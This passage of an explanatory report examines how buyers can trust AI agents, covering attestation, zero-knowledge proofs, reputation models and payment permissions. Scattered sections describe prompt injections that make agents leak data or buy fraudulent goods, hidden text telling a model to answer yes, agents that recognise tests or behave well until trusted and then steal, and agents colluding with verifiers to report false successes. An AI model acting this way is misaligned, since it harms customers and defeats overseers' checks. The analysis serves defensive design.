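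Someone still has to decide what to prove. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of the code behind the Signal messaging protocol. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines describing the processor and the properties to prove. People can read those lines instead of the proof, which is about 250 times longer, but a mistake in them could make a valid proof irrelevant.

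Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that specification is now the bottleneck. They have an interest in this claim because they work for a company that sells verification services, but their example supports it. An Anthropic engineer had Claude Opus 5.5 translate a software package into formal language, and a couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes. The exercise found real bugs but did not establish that the rest of the code was correct.

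Catalini and colleagues argue that more computing power doesn't make checking cheaper. Formal proof is a clear exception, because a computer does the checking. But a person still has to judge whether the proved claim is the one that matters, and the argument fits that work better.

If the furniture firm asked the cleaning agent for a program to run on the firm's own computer, it could also ask for a proof that the program never removes a record without listing it. The firm could then check the proof instead of reading the code.

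### The gap between verifiable and open-ended work

Success with proofs may be a poor guide to tasks whose results are harder to verify. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of whether agents could conduct open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. These results are early, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests with better models.

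One likely reason for the gap is that developers can automatically reward a model for a valid proof or for code that passes its tests, but have no equally reliable way to reward good advice. If so, agents will tend to improve fastest at work that strangers can already check. A customer buying advice would then be relying on a less reliable agent whose work is also harder to check, and would have more reason to want a record of past results or some way to recover a loss.

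The gap could also narrow, because people can sometimes break open-ended work into parts that are easier to check, as Tomašev and colleagues recommend. The furniture firm can't verify advice to stop selling benches, but it can check the sales figures behind the advice. That would catch invented data but not poor judgement.

### Hardware attestation

To find out whether anything was copied, the firm needs to know what happened on the operator's computer. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that isolates a program and its data from the rest of the machine, including software the owner controls. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) reports that this kind of technology already helps build nearly half of the blocks on Ethereum, a large blockchain.

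Such a chip can also produce an attestation. The details differ between manufacturers, but a typical exchange between the firm and the cleaning agent's operator would go like this:

1. The operator publishes the cleaning software. The firm, or an auditor it trusts, reads the software and computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character.
2. The operator starts the software in the protected area. The chip measures it by computing a hash of what has actually loaded.
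3. The firm sends a random number. The chip puts this number, the measurement and a new encryption key into a report, and signs the report with a secret key that stays in the hardware.
4. The firm checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate. It also confirms that the random number is there, which rules out an old report, and that the measurement matches the published fingerprint.
5. The firm encrypts the customer list with the key from the report, so that only the measured software can open it.

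If the software contains no instruction to save the list or send it elsewhere, and the chip works as intended, the operator never sees the names. This goes much further towards ruling out copying than any check of the finished file.

Running a model this way reduces performance only modestly. In *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Chrapek and colleagues found that the protected mode of Nvidia's H100 chips reduced throughput for language models by 4–8%.

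The hardware's security is a bigger concern. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack on the protected areas of recent Intel and AMD server processors. For under $1,000, they built a device that sits between the processor and its memory and records the data passing through. They used it to extract secret signing keys, which would let an attacker produce a valid attestation for software that was not running in a protected area. Intel and AMD do not design these products to withstand physical attacks of this kind.

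That limit may be reasonable for a large cloud company with guarded buildings, but it matters more when the stranger owns the machine. A thief who expects to sell customer lists for more than $1,000 could recover the cost of the device with one job. The furniture firm would therefore want to know where the chip is and who can touch it, which the signature alone doesn't establish.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of a model's computation

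A provider can also prove mathematically that it ran a particular model, without relying on a chip maker. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that customers who use a model through an intermediary might want this proof, because they cannot tell from the answers whether the intermediary has secretly substituted a cheaper model or an attacker has altered the text on the way.

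The provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint of the model's weights that fixes which model it has to use. To answer a question, the model carries out billions of additions and multiplications. The provider records the intermediate results and writes the rules they must follow as equations. For example, if one step multiplies x by y to get z, the record must satisfy xy − z = 0.

Checking every equation would take about as long as running the model, so the proof combines them into a claim that two polynomials are identical. A polynomial is an expression such as 3x² + 2x + 5, and its degree is the highest power of x. Two different polynomials of degree at most d can agree at no more than d values of x. If the checker picks a value at random from p possibilities, a false claim survives with a probability of at most

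d / p

If d is a billion and p is 2¹²⁸, that is less than one in 10²⁹. In practice, the provider usually derives the "random" value from a hash of its own commitments, so it can't choose a convenient one. The customer receives a short proof and checks it against the commitment, the question and the answer.

The proof is zero-knowledge if it keeps everything else hidden, such as the model's weights. Allen and colleagues warn that developers often use the term for any short proof of a computation, including ones that hide nothing.

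Checking such a proof usually takes far less computing than repeating the work, but producing one takes far more. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang reported that they could prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. An agent may call its model a thousand times in a job, and at 15 minutes each the proofs would take more than ten days. Anthropic announced progress in November 2026 with a new system called FlashProve. In a late 2025 comparison of trust models, Hu and Rong considered purely cryptographic methods too computationally demanding or impractical for coordinating agents in real time, so reducing the computing required would remove one of their main objections.

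The software also has to implement the mathematics correctly. Gunton examined a project to formally verify parts of SP1 Hypercube, a system that generates proofs of this kind. The project established strong security properties for those parts, but it had known limitations, and researchers later found more gaps.

### What the two methods show about an agent

The two methods protect different parties, as the database job illustrates.

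| | Hardware attestation | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| What the firm has to trust | The chip's maker and its physical protection | The mathematics and the proof software |
| Can it hide the customer list from the operator? | Yes, if the hardware holds | No, if the operator runs the model |
| Can it hide the operator's model from the firm? | Yes | Yes |
| Extra cost | A few per cent in tests on H100 chips | Much higher, but falling |
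| Does it show that the agent behaves well? | No | No |

The last row shows the main limit on both. If a model merges the wrong J. Martins, or inserts a hidden instruction into the database, a valid proof still confirms that this model produced that output. Hu and Rong similarly note that proofs do not directly solve the problem of misaligned goals.

This may not matter much for a simple program, because the firm can read it and predict what it will do. But the firm can't predict what a language model will do by reading its weights and instructions. If the agent can also send email, a prompt injection in a record could lead it to leak the list while the attestation remains valid.

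Both methods are more useful alongside other evidence. A tester's report on the cleaning agent is of little use if the operator can replace the model the next day, but an attestation can show that the model on the server is the one the tester examined. The attestation also needs to cover the prompt, and it doesn't solve the problem of agents that recognise tests.

### A model as a neutral third party

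Sometimes checking the work would require both sides to reveal something they want to keep secret. The furniture firm wants to know whether the cleaning agent's method works on the firm's real records, but won't show them to the agent's operator. The operator doesn't want to reveal the method. They could both give their secrets to a person they trust, but that would cost more than a $200 job justifies.

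Secure multiparty computation, a long-established cryptographic technique, partly solves this problem. It lets people calculate a joint result without showing one another their inputs. In a classic example, two millionaires find out who is richer without disclosing their wealth. The technique works well for simple calculations with exact rules. It is much less practical when a large language model has to make a judgement, such as whether two untidy records describe the same person, because running the model this way takes a great deal of extra computing.

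*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible with Cryptography* (Shumailov et al., 2025) proposes an alternative in which a capable model takes the place of the trusted person. The model's environment limits its inputs and outputs, controls where information can flow, and keeps nothing afterwards. Attestation could show both parties that the agreed model and restrictions are in place.

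For the database job, the firm would supply 500 records with duplicates it had already identified, and the operator would supply its method. The model would apply the method and return only a yes or no on whether the method found at least 95% of the duplicates. The system would then erase everything else. This makes the model's trustworthiness less important, because even a model that tried to leak the list could output only yes or no.

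The parties would have to agree to restrict the number of questions as well as their form. One yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so n answers can distinguish up to 2ⁿ possibilities. Fifteen answers can distinguish up to 32,768, enough to single out one of the firm's 20,000 customers.

An answer can be wrong even when the output is narrow. The operator could hide text in its method telling the model to answer yes, and neither party could inspect the model's reasoning without risking the other's secrets. Relying on a model gives weaker protection than ordinary cryptography because it depends on the model's judgement and resistance to manipulation. Shumailov and colleagues propose it for problems that cryptography cannot yet handle efficiently, and showed that models could already solve some simple classic ones.

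A more capable model could settle harder questions and might be more difficult to fool. Agents that can design their own protocols, as ARIA hopes, could set up such an arrangement for a small job without a lawyer. But both sides would still rely on a third party that neither controls.

### Capable models and the cryptography behind the checks

Attestations and proofs depend on cryptography that nobody can break in practice, and AI models are becoming better at finding weaknesses in cryptographic schemes. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that researchers found in July with Claude Mythos Preview. Neither affected systems in use, but one significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other improved on existing attacks against reduced versions of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting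 data with a shared key.

A stranger can also check the HAWK attack more easily than the AES result. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that anyone can run the attack on a weaker version of HAWK and see within hours whether it recovers the keys. The AES result is a subtler gain in speed. A machine-checked proof could help, but experts would often still have to confirm that it proves the right statement.

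On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced more serious findings. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and were withholding their methods. The companies did not consider the findings an immediate threat to the public. They said the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency, which rest on different mathematics.

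The companies did not name the affected algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell whether any form of attestation is at risk. Current Intel and AMD chips sign their attestations with elliptic-curve signatures, which predate the post-quantum standards. An attacker who could forge those signatures could imitate a protected server without touching a chip. Forged signatures would also undermine the signed permissions that show a counterparty what an agent may do. Some proof systems also use elliptic curves, but others need only hash functions, so a single discovery would not necessarily break them all.

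An attacker can also store encrypted messages and read them later if the cipher is broken. If the furniture firm sent its customer list under a cipher that was broken two years later, anyone who had recorded the message could then read the list. Replacing the cipher at that point would protect only new messages.

Capability also helps repair the damage. Anthropic and OpenAI argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. The proofs by Chaudhuri and colleagues cover Signal's post-quantum method for setting up a conversation. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than originally planned. Strangers may have to wait longer for the same protection, because the furniture firm cannot use a safer signature until the operator's chip can produce one.

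## Reputation and why it can fail

The furniture firm can check the finished database and the chip's signature, but these checks don't show how the operator treated earlier customers. If those customers left reviews, the firm can learn from their experience with very little effort.

A reputation system protects customers in two ways. It lets them avoid agents with poor records, and it deters misconduct, because an operator that cheats loses future customers. Deterrence doesn't help with an honest but clumsy agent, which doesn't choose to fail, but bad reviews can warn the next customer. A skilled but dishonest agent may have perfect reviews until the day it steals, so customers get no warning. The system then protects them only if the prospect of losing those reviews deters the theft.

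### Cheap pseudonyms

Reputation deters cheating less when it is easy to start again under a new name. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick modelled this in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) with a large population of players who meet at random, play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and can change their names freely. A cheat can always become a newcomer, so no punishment can leave it worse off than a newcomer. Cheating therefore leaves a player worse off only if everyone treats newcomers badly.

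Friedman and Resnick describe the distrust that newcomers face at first as "paying their dues". They proved that no other arrangement sustains much more cooperation in a large population where players sometimes make mistakes. Honest newcomers therefore face distrust because of whitewashing, in which other people escape a bad reputation by taking a new identity.

They also discussed two ways to reduce this problem. An entry fee makes a new name expensive, but it shuts out people who would earn little. Or an issuer could give each person one free pseudonym that they can't replace, using cryptography to hide which pseudonym belongs to whom. For AI agents, the issuer would have to count the people or firms behind them, because an operator can make a thousand copies of an agent.

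Reputation has value in human markets. In a field experiment published in 2006, Resnick and colleagues had an established eBay seller offer matched batches of vintage postcards under his usual name and under new ones. Buyers were willing to pay about 8% more when he used the established name. Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu found in 2010 that an eBay seller's weekly sales growth typically fell from 5% to −8% after the first negative review. Sellers also received more negative reviews than usual just before they left eBay, as we would expect if some stopped protecting a reputation they no longer needed.

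However, a company ran eBay's review system. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) points out that a central platform can suspend accounts, keep transaction histories and require verified payment details. A dishonest seller may therefore lose more than a rating. The eBay results are weaker evidence about markets where anyone can create an agent and nobody can exclude its operator.

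### When a good reputation makes theft attractive

Gatta and colleagues model an agent that decides in each period whether to work honestly or steal what customers have entrusted to it. Their model can include a deposit, but the version without one has these parts:

- F, the agent's average review score, from 0 to 1
- M, the maturity of its record, also from 0 to 1, which measures how much recent evidence supports the score
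- v(F, M), the value of the business that customers entrust to the agent in one period
- f, the share of that value the agent earns as a fee
- θ, the share it could steal
- K, the cost of restarting after a theft
- β, the discount factor, which is the value today of £1 in the next period

A higher score and a longer record both bring in more business, and each makes the other more valuable. A score of 98% attracts more customers after 1,000 jobs than after three.

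An honest agent earns fv, minus the cost of its effort, and its score then moves towards the rating that this effort earns. A thief takes θv, pays K, and begins the next period with almost no reputation. Let V be the value today of everything the agent will earn from a given starting point if it makes the best choice each time. The agent steals if

θv − K + βV(new identity) > fv − e + βV(updated record)

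where e is the cost of effort. A better reputation raises both sides. It brings more future fees, which the agent would lose by stealing, but it also puts more money within the agent's reach.

The balance is easiest to see when scores change very slowly. An honest agent then handles about the same volume in every period, and its fees are worth

fv + βfv + β²fv + … = fv / (1 − β)

An agent that steals gains θv once, plus whatever it can then earn as a newcomer, which doesn't depend on v. An extra pound of business therefore adds θ to the value of theft and f / (1 − β) to the value of honesty. As the agent's reputation improves, the temptation to steal grows if θ is larger than f / (1 − β) and shrinks if it is smaller.

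Gatta and colleagues set the fee at 6% and the share an agent can steal at 70% for most of their numerical work. If β is 0.9, each pound of regular business is worth 60p to an honest agent and 70p to a thief. With their restart cost, the formula for slow-moving scores implies that the agent works honestly until it reaches about 45% of the maximum volume, and steals above that. If β is 0.95, the same pound is worth £1.20 in fees, and the agent never steals.

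The impatient agent in this example behaves well while customers are testing it and steals once they trust it. Tomašev and colleagues propose graduated authority, in which a good record brings an agent larger jobs and less oversight. A good record can therefore also increase how much the agent can steal. Reputation works better when the fees an agent expects grow faster than its opportunities for theft.

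Gatta and colleagues also solved the full model numerically and measured the share of possible reputations at which an agent would steal. This share was smaller for more patient agents. The formula for slow-moving scores closely matched the full solution when each update gave new information a weight of 0.1%, but the match worsened as the weight rose towards 20%. At these higher weights, a better reputation increased the temptation to steal in some parts of the reputation range and reduced it in others.

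They also compared a thief that starts again under a new name with one that keeps its name and takes a bad rating. Theft was generally attractive in more cases when the thief kept its name, because it also kept its established record. If a new rating counts for 5% of the score, an agent with a score of 95% that steals and gets a zero drops only to about 90%. A platform would deter theft better by removing the whole record than by averaging in one more rating, but somebody would first have to establish that a theft took place.

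Reputation affects how hard agents work as well as whether they steal. In the model, agents that always stay honest put in less effort as their score rises, because an agent with a near-perfect score has little to gain from improving it. They put in more effort as their record matures, because each improvement in the score becomes more valuable.

Gatta and colleagues use illustrative numbers and assume that reviews are honest and that a theft always damages the thief's record. These assumptions make reputation look more effective, so real systems may deter theft less than the model suggests.

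### A worked example of theft

A simplified case with illustrative figures shows how much depends on the time it takes to rebuild a reputation. Suppose an agent handles £1,000 of customers' money per period and earns a 5% fee, or £50. It could steal all the money, restarting costs nothing, and β is 0.99. After a theft, it earns nothing for N periods and then returns to its old volume.

Stealing gains £1,000. The agent gives up its fee in the period of the theft and in the N periods that follow, so the fees it forfeits are worth

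50 × (1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99ᴺ) = 5,000 × (1 − 0.99ᴺ⁺¹)

| Periods needed to rebuild | Gain from theft | Fees forfeited | More profitable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | £1,000 | £523 | Theft |
| 21 | £1,000 | £992 | Theft, barely |
| 30 | £1,000 | £1,338 | Honesty |

The agent does better by staying honest if rebuilding its reputation takes more than about 21 periods. Doubling its volume would double both the gain from cheating and the forfeited fees, so the size of the business doesn't affect this threshold.

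If stealing once is profitable, an agent can profit by doing it repeatedly. An agent that needs 10 periods to rebuild can steal, recover and steal again, which is worth about £9,550 in total, compared with £5,000 for permanent honesty. A restart cost of just over £477 would make honesty the better choice. This is the reasoning behind an entry fee, but every honest newcomer would pay it too.

Reputation also depends on detection, and a stolen customer list may leave no trace. Even if rebuilding a reputation takes 30 periods, theft is profitable when the chance of discovery is less than about three in four.

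Greater capability can make an agent harder to deter because it can rebuild its reputation faster. Suppose buyers trust any agent that has completed 300 jobs, and each period lasts a day. An agent that does 10 jobs a day needs 30 days to recover from a theft, while one that does 30 a day needs only 10. That increase in speed moves an agent from the bottom row of the table to the top. Buyers could look at the age of a record instead of the number of jobs, but an operator could create spare identities in advance and let them age.

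Greater capability can raise or lower an agent's fees, which strengthens or weakens the deterrent. If better work lets the agent charge 10%, the prospect of spending about 10 periods rebuilding its reputation is enough to deter theft. If competition between capable agents pushes the fee below 1%, all future fees together are worth less than £1,000, and even permanent exclusion would not deter the agent. Cheap, fast agents attract buyers, but a reputation system deters them least.

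### A public registry of agents

ERC-8004 is a standard for public registries where anyone can create an agent identity and almost anyone can review it. The registries run on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single operator needs to control. One registry holds the identities, each a digital token that can point to a file describing the agent's services, and a second stores reviews. Both opened on Ethereum on 29 January 2026, and on BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base a few days later. The standard also provides for a third registry to record independent checks of agents' work, but it was not yet operating on these blockchains.

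*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* covers every registration and review on the three blockchains up to 13 May 2026, with 173,473 registrations and more than 150,000 reviews.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that declares a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviews | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
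| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no reviews once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of pushing a score past 90 | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

Most of the registered identities were not working agents. On Ethereum, 53% had no link to a file, and 446 batch transactions created almost half of the total. One description of a trading agent appeared in 49,187 registrations, nearly all of them on BSC. Even the low percentages in the table may be too high, because they count agents that declared a service, and a declared address may not lead to a working service. Some of the empty registrations are legitimate, since anyone can reserve an identity before building an agent, and platforms register identities in bulk and pass them on to their users.

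The review scores didn't all measure the same thing, so their average has no clear meaning. Reviewers could enter almost any number and label it as they liked. Some used a scale of 0 to 5, others used 0 to 100, and 730 entries on Base recorded an agent's revenue.

A plain average is also easy to move. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, a reviewer can change the average to any target τ by submitting a single rating of

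(n + 1)τ − nm

The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9. The registry would have accepted a single rating of about −155,000, which would have reduced that average to zero. Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would help, but not enough, because the median agent on each blockchain needed only one more perfect rating to pass 90.

Reviewers didn't have to show that they had used the agent. At least 98.7% of reviews on each blockchain had neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task. Only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had ever sent the kind of payment that agents there usually accept. The only firm rule barred owners and authorised operators from reviewing their own agents, and they could evade it by opening another wallet.

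A fake review on Base cost about a quarter of a cent. Among agents there whose income the researchers could trace, the median agent had received $0.70, about 259 times as much. But that is still very little money, and the researchers did not show that anyone had lost money by trusting a false score. The registry may have attracted so much automated activity partly because few people used it for real business.

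The standard's designers warn that the raw average is open to Sybil attacks, and they expect buyers or outside services to choose which reviewers to count instead of relying on it. Choosing reviewers is the hardest part of the problem, and no general system for rating them had emerged by May 2026.

### How the researchers identified coordinated reviewers

Every wallet needs some of the blockchain's own currency to pay transaction fees, so somebody has to fund a new wallet before it can post a review. The researchers found the first wallet to fund each reviewer and traced the funding back to its source. They treated reviewers with a common source as a possible coordinated group, even if the reviewers were active on different blockchains.

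This method could flag innocent people. If two strangers buy currency from the same exchange, their first funds may come from the same exchange wallet. A sponsor that pays new users' fees would create a similar link. The researchers excluded funding from smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), but they do not report removing exchange or sponsor wallets, and they give no error rate. A careful attacker could also escape detection by funding each wallet from a different source. The flagged shares therefore do not reliably estimate how many reviewers were fake.

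Other evidence suggests that some reviews were coordinated. On Base, the researchers traced 80 wallets to one operator. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 wallets then stopped making transactions. On BSC, 20 linked wallets posted 21,863 reviews, and 73% of their scores were exactly 70. Independent reviewers would be unlikely to produce these patterns.

Coordinated reviews sometimes made agents look worse. Among agents that also had unflagged reviews, removing the reviews flagged as coordinated lowered the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but raised it by 9 on BSC. Some of the activity may have been automated testing or an attempt to make the registry look busy, but it would still mislead a buyer who took the reviews for the opinions of separate customers.

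There is reason to doubt the scores even without the flags. On BSC, 76 reviewers wrote an average of 387 reviews each, and none of the reviews contained evidence of a transaction. Reviews were similarly concentrated among the first 10,000 agents on Ethereum, where a single address had written 645 of the 980 reviews (Liu, 2026, *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*).

### Proposed repairs to the registry

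*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* recommends several changes, some of them simple improvements in record-keeping. The registry would distinguish working agents from reserved identities and give each kind of rating a fixed unit and range. It would also replace the plain average with a median or similar measure and limit how much any one reviewer can contribute. These changes would stop a single absurd rating from ruining a score, but an operator with 1,000 wallets could still pose as 1,000 reviewers.

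A stronger proposal is to require each review to refer to a payment or task that the registry can verify. Verification is essential because reviewers can otherwise invent the proof. On Base, where nothing prevented this, the researchers flagged 92.6% of the reviews that claimed proof of payment, the same share as among reviews without evidence.

Even a real payment may not come from a real customer. An operator could use one of its wallets to buy a $200 job from its own agent and post a glowing review, losing only the transaction fees and any commission. Requiring payment therefore makes manipulation more expensive when the platform takes a large commission, but has little effect when nearly all the money returns to the operator.

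The remaining repairs address this weakness by making influence more expensive or by counting people instead of wallets. Reviewers could stake money and lose it if someone successfully disputed their review, or the registry could give more weight to reviewers who have made larger payments. It could also group wallets by their source of funds or by a verified identity, and limit each group's influence. Someone would have to settle the disputes or verify the identities. The researchers did not build or test any of the repairs.

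### What a record describes after the agent changes

A genuine review can also become misleading. It describes the work of one combination of model, instructions, tools and operator, every part of which can later change while the review stays attached to the same identity.

Under ERC-8004, an owner can edit an agent's file or transfer its identity to someone else. A transfer clears the agent's payment address, but the reviews stay with the identity, so a thief could buy a good record. Liu found that 1,816 of the first 10,000 agents on Ethereum changed hands in roughly the first two weeks. More than four-fifths of these transfers came within about a day and a half of the first registration, when few agents could have earned a valuable reputation. Many were probably made by platforms passing identities to their users.

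The worked example suggests that if building a reputation takes 10 periods, an honest newcomer would pay up to about £478 to buy one, since that is the value of the fees it would otherwise miss. A thief would pay up to £1,000. If building takes 30 periods, the honest buyer would pay up to about £1,300 and could outbid the thief. Quick rebuilding therefore makes honest agents more likely to steal and thieves more likely to buy the reputations that come up for sale.

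A change of model affects the two functions of reputation differently. Suppose the cleaning agent has completed 3,000 jobs without a failure. By the 3/n rule, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.1%. The operator then switches to a cheaper model. If the new version has completed 100 jobs without a failure, its upper bound is 3%. The older jobs are still some evidence that the operator doesn't steal, because the operator hasn't changed.

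One solution would be to keep a separate record for each exact combination of model and instructions. This would be precise, but each update would erase the agent's history. An operator that improves its instructions every week would never build a long record, and it might delay a security fix to protect its score. If AI models keep improving quickly, records will soon stop being useful.

A record for the underlying model would grow much faster than one for a single operator. If 1,000 operators used the same model for 10 jobs each, buyers could learn from 10,000 jobs. But they would learn little from the pooled record about any one operator's honesty or instructions.

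A reputation record for the operator survives model updates and deters misconduct best, because the operator usually decides whether to keep a stolen list. But an operator with a good record could still release a poor new model, so the furniture firm would want two records, one for the operator's conduct and one for the current version's performance. An attestation could show when the version changed.

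Reviewers can also blame the wrong party. Tomašev and colleagues describe a trustworthy agent that loses its reputation by carrying out a malicious person's instructions. They want audits to distinguish an agent's own failures from harm caused by following orders, and they want agents to question or refuse suspicious requests. Without such an audit, a bad review might hurt the agent's developer for something a user did.

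### More specific and better-supported records

People who defend reputation usually have something better in mind than one public score. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish reputation, a public and verifiable history, from trust, a private threshold that each buyer sets for a particular job.

One proposal is to replace the single score with a portfolio of signed credentials, each covering a particular skill. For example, a recognised industry body might certify that an agent can translate legal documents. A buyer would check the signature and decide how much to trust the issuer. This helps with agents that build up their scores on easy work, because 1,000 simple translations would not earn a credential for contracts.

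*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a similar system for agents that write and check software. Each agent would have separate records, called reputation cards, for different types of work. Every entry would include the outcome of a job and the method used to verify it. A review by an expert who tried to break the software would count for more than an automated test, and recent work would count for more than old work.

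In one example, two agents are candidates for a security audit of a program that controls $10 million. The first has completed 500 debugging jobs, with a 92% success rate confirmed by automated tests, and ten security audits checked only by automated scanners. The second has completed 50 debugging jobs and 30 security audits, and experts who checked those audits found that 85% were successful. A single score would probably rank the first agent higher, but separate cards for debugging and security audits show that the second is the better choice for this job.

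Dividing a record into categories makes it more precise but leaves less evidence in each category. If an agent succeeds in about 85% of 30 audits, a 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from roughly 68% to 94%, which is a wide range when $10 million is at stake. A new agent would have no relevant record.

Chishti and colleagues suggest that newcomers could begin with demonstration tasks or work in a restricted environment, but they leave the right balance to future research. They also warn that agents could learn to pass familiar tests without being competent, and that an agent and its verifier could collude to report false successes. Assigning verifiers at random would make such collusion harder. They propose a design for the system but report no experiment with it.

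Tomašev and colleagues also consider scoring how an agent works, including how clear its reasoning is and whether it follows safety rules. This could reveal a careless method that happened to produce a good result. The score would be less useful against a deceptive agent, because the written reasoning may not match what the model computed.

Agents would not necessarily respond well to better records. In CoopEval, the records were accurate and free, yet reputation raised cooperation less than contracts did.

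### Whether reputation can work without outside checks

Each of these improvements reintroduces a third party. A signed credential is only as trustworthy as its issuer. A review with evidence depends on a payment system that can confirm the purchase, and on someone who can tell a real customer from the operator paying with a second wallet. A persistent identity requires an issuer that can refuse to give the same operator a second one, which in practice means linking the agent to a person or company.

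Reputation deters an operator partly through the threat of lost business, but that threat is credible only if someone else prevents whitewashing and keeps out fake reviews. Reputation that works as a deterrent is therefore an external check. The worked example assumes both protections when it has a thief wait N periods. If the operator can open a new account and buy a hundred reviews for 27 cents, N is close to zero.

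Reputation depends less on enforcement when it is used as information. Reviews from customers the firm already trusts can help even if the agent could change its name tomorrow. A more capable agent could also compare thousands of reviews and notice that 80 accounts behaved identically. But a capable attacker could avoid leaving such evidence by varying the wording, timing and scores of its fake reviews.

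The furniture firm can avoid the registry by giving the cleaning agent small jobs first and keeping its own record. This record would contain no fake reviews, but it could still miss a theft or a change of model. It also takes time to build, and the firm won't have it for the first job, when it must decide whether to hand over any customer data.

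## Establishing who is behind an agent and what it may do

A bad review or a lawsuit can deter an operator only if somebody can connect the agent to that operator. To make this connection, a counterparty must answer four separate questions: which software is making the request, who operates it, whom it represents, and what that person or organisation has allowed it to do.

A right answer to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. Suppose a shopping agent contacts a furniture firm and claims that a customer, Ms Patel, has asked it to buy her a garden bench for no more than £200. The firm might correctly identify the software and the company that runs it, but a thief could have taken over Ms Patel's account. Or the agent might really represent Ms Patel, but she might have asked it only to compare prices.

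### One purchase, from permission to receipt

Payment companies have worked out some of the most detailed answers. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, which Google contributed to an industry standards body, covers how a customer authorises a purchase in advance and how others check it. Lohe and Allen, in *Securing agentic commerce*, explain how Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for websites, checks the signatures of agents registered with Visa or Mastercard. If Ms Patel's purchase used both systems, it would go roughly like this:

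1. Ms Patel approves a signed permission for one bench, costing at most £200, that expires on Friday. She does this on a screen run by ordinary code instead of a language model. The permission includes the agent's public key, so no other agent can use it.
2. The agent signs its request to the firm's website with its private key. The request includes a start and end time, a number that the agent uses only once, and a tag showing whether it is browsing or paying.
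3. Cloudflare finds the agent's public key in Visa's or Mastercard's directory and checks the signature. It rejects the request if the time has run out or the number has appeared before, which stops anyone from copying an old request and sending it again.
4. The firm signs a description of the order, which is one bench at £180. The agent signs its acceptance, which includes a hash of that description, so a later change to the item or price would be obvious.
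5. Ms Patel's payment provider checks the order against her limits before it releases a payment credential. The firm checks the order against her limits too before it completes the sale.
6. The firm and its payment processor return signed receipts. Together with the permission, these are evidence of what each party approved if there is a dispute.
7. If Ms Patel changes her mind, she cancels the permission. Anyone who might accept it then has to find out in time, so AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish the task.

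### Where the checks fail

Each step leaves something unproved.

| Step | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|
| Permission | The agent drafts it, so Ms Patel may approve a misunderstanding |
| Signed request | A thief who has the agent's private key can sign new requests |
| Directory lookup | A dishonest operator may have registered |
| Check of the order | The bench may be within the limit but too big for the garden |
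| Receipt | It records the sale but doesn't return anyone's money |
| Cancellation | A seller that hasn't heard about it may accept the old permission |

A hijacked agent is a harder case, because it still holds valid credentials. AP2 treats a shopping agent as a potential attacker and requires ordinary code to do the checking. But a fraudulent shop could hide a prompt injection on its website and get the agent to buy a £199 bench that will never arrive. The agent's signature and Ms Patel's permission would both be genuine, so the order would pass every check. The permission would still limit her loss to £200. In the decision rule, these checks do more to reduce L, the size of a loss, than q, the chance of one.

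The limit works only if someone tracks the total spent. Under AP2, an agent that has used a permission must not present another one unless it receives a rejection. This rule relies on the agent to comply, and a hijacked agent could ignore it. If it presented the same £200 permission to ten shops at once, each shop would see a valid permission, and the total could reach £2,000 unless the payment provider or card network noticed.

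Honest agents can also exceed a limit that spans several purchases. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a consumer who lets an agent spend $300 a month on groceries. The first three purchases may stay within the limit and the fourth may exceed it, even though the payment credential is still valid and the shop has done nothing wrong. EMVCo (2026), the technical body for card payments, has proposed "Intent Services", a shared record that shops and payment companies could consult before, during and after a purchase. This would make it easier to track spending against such limits, but it would also collect people's instructions to their agents in one place.

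The kind of limit used for spending doesn't work well for data. The furniture firm could give the data-cleaning agent a signed permission to read 20,000 customer records until Friday, and the agent could copy them all without exceeding it. Public services have a similar problem. Liivak (2026) points out in *The infrastructure that makes agent-compatible public services possible* that an agent with a valid mandate and the right credentials can still apply for a benefit the citizen isn't eligible for.

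### Identity binding and certification

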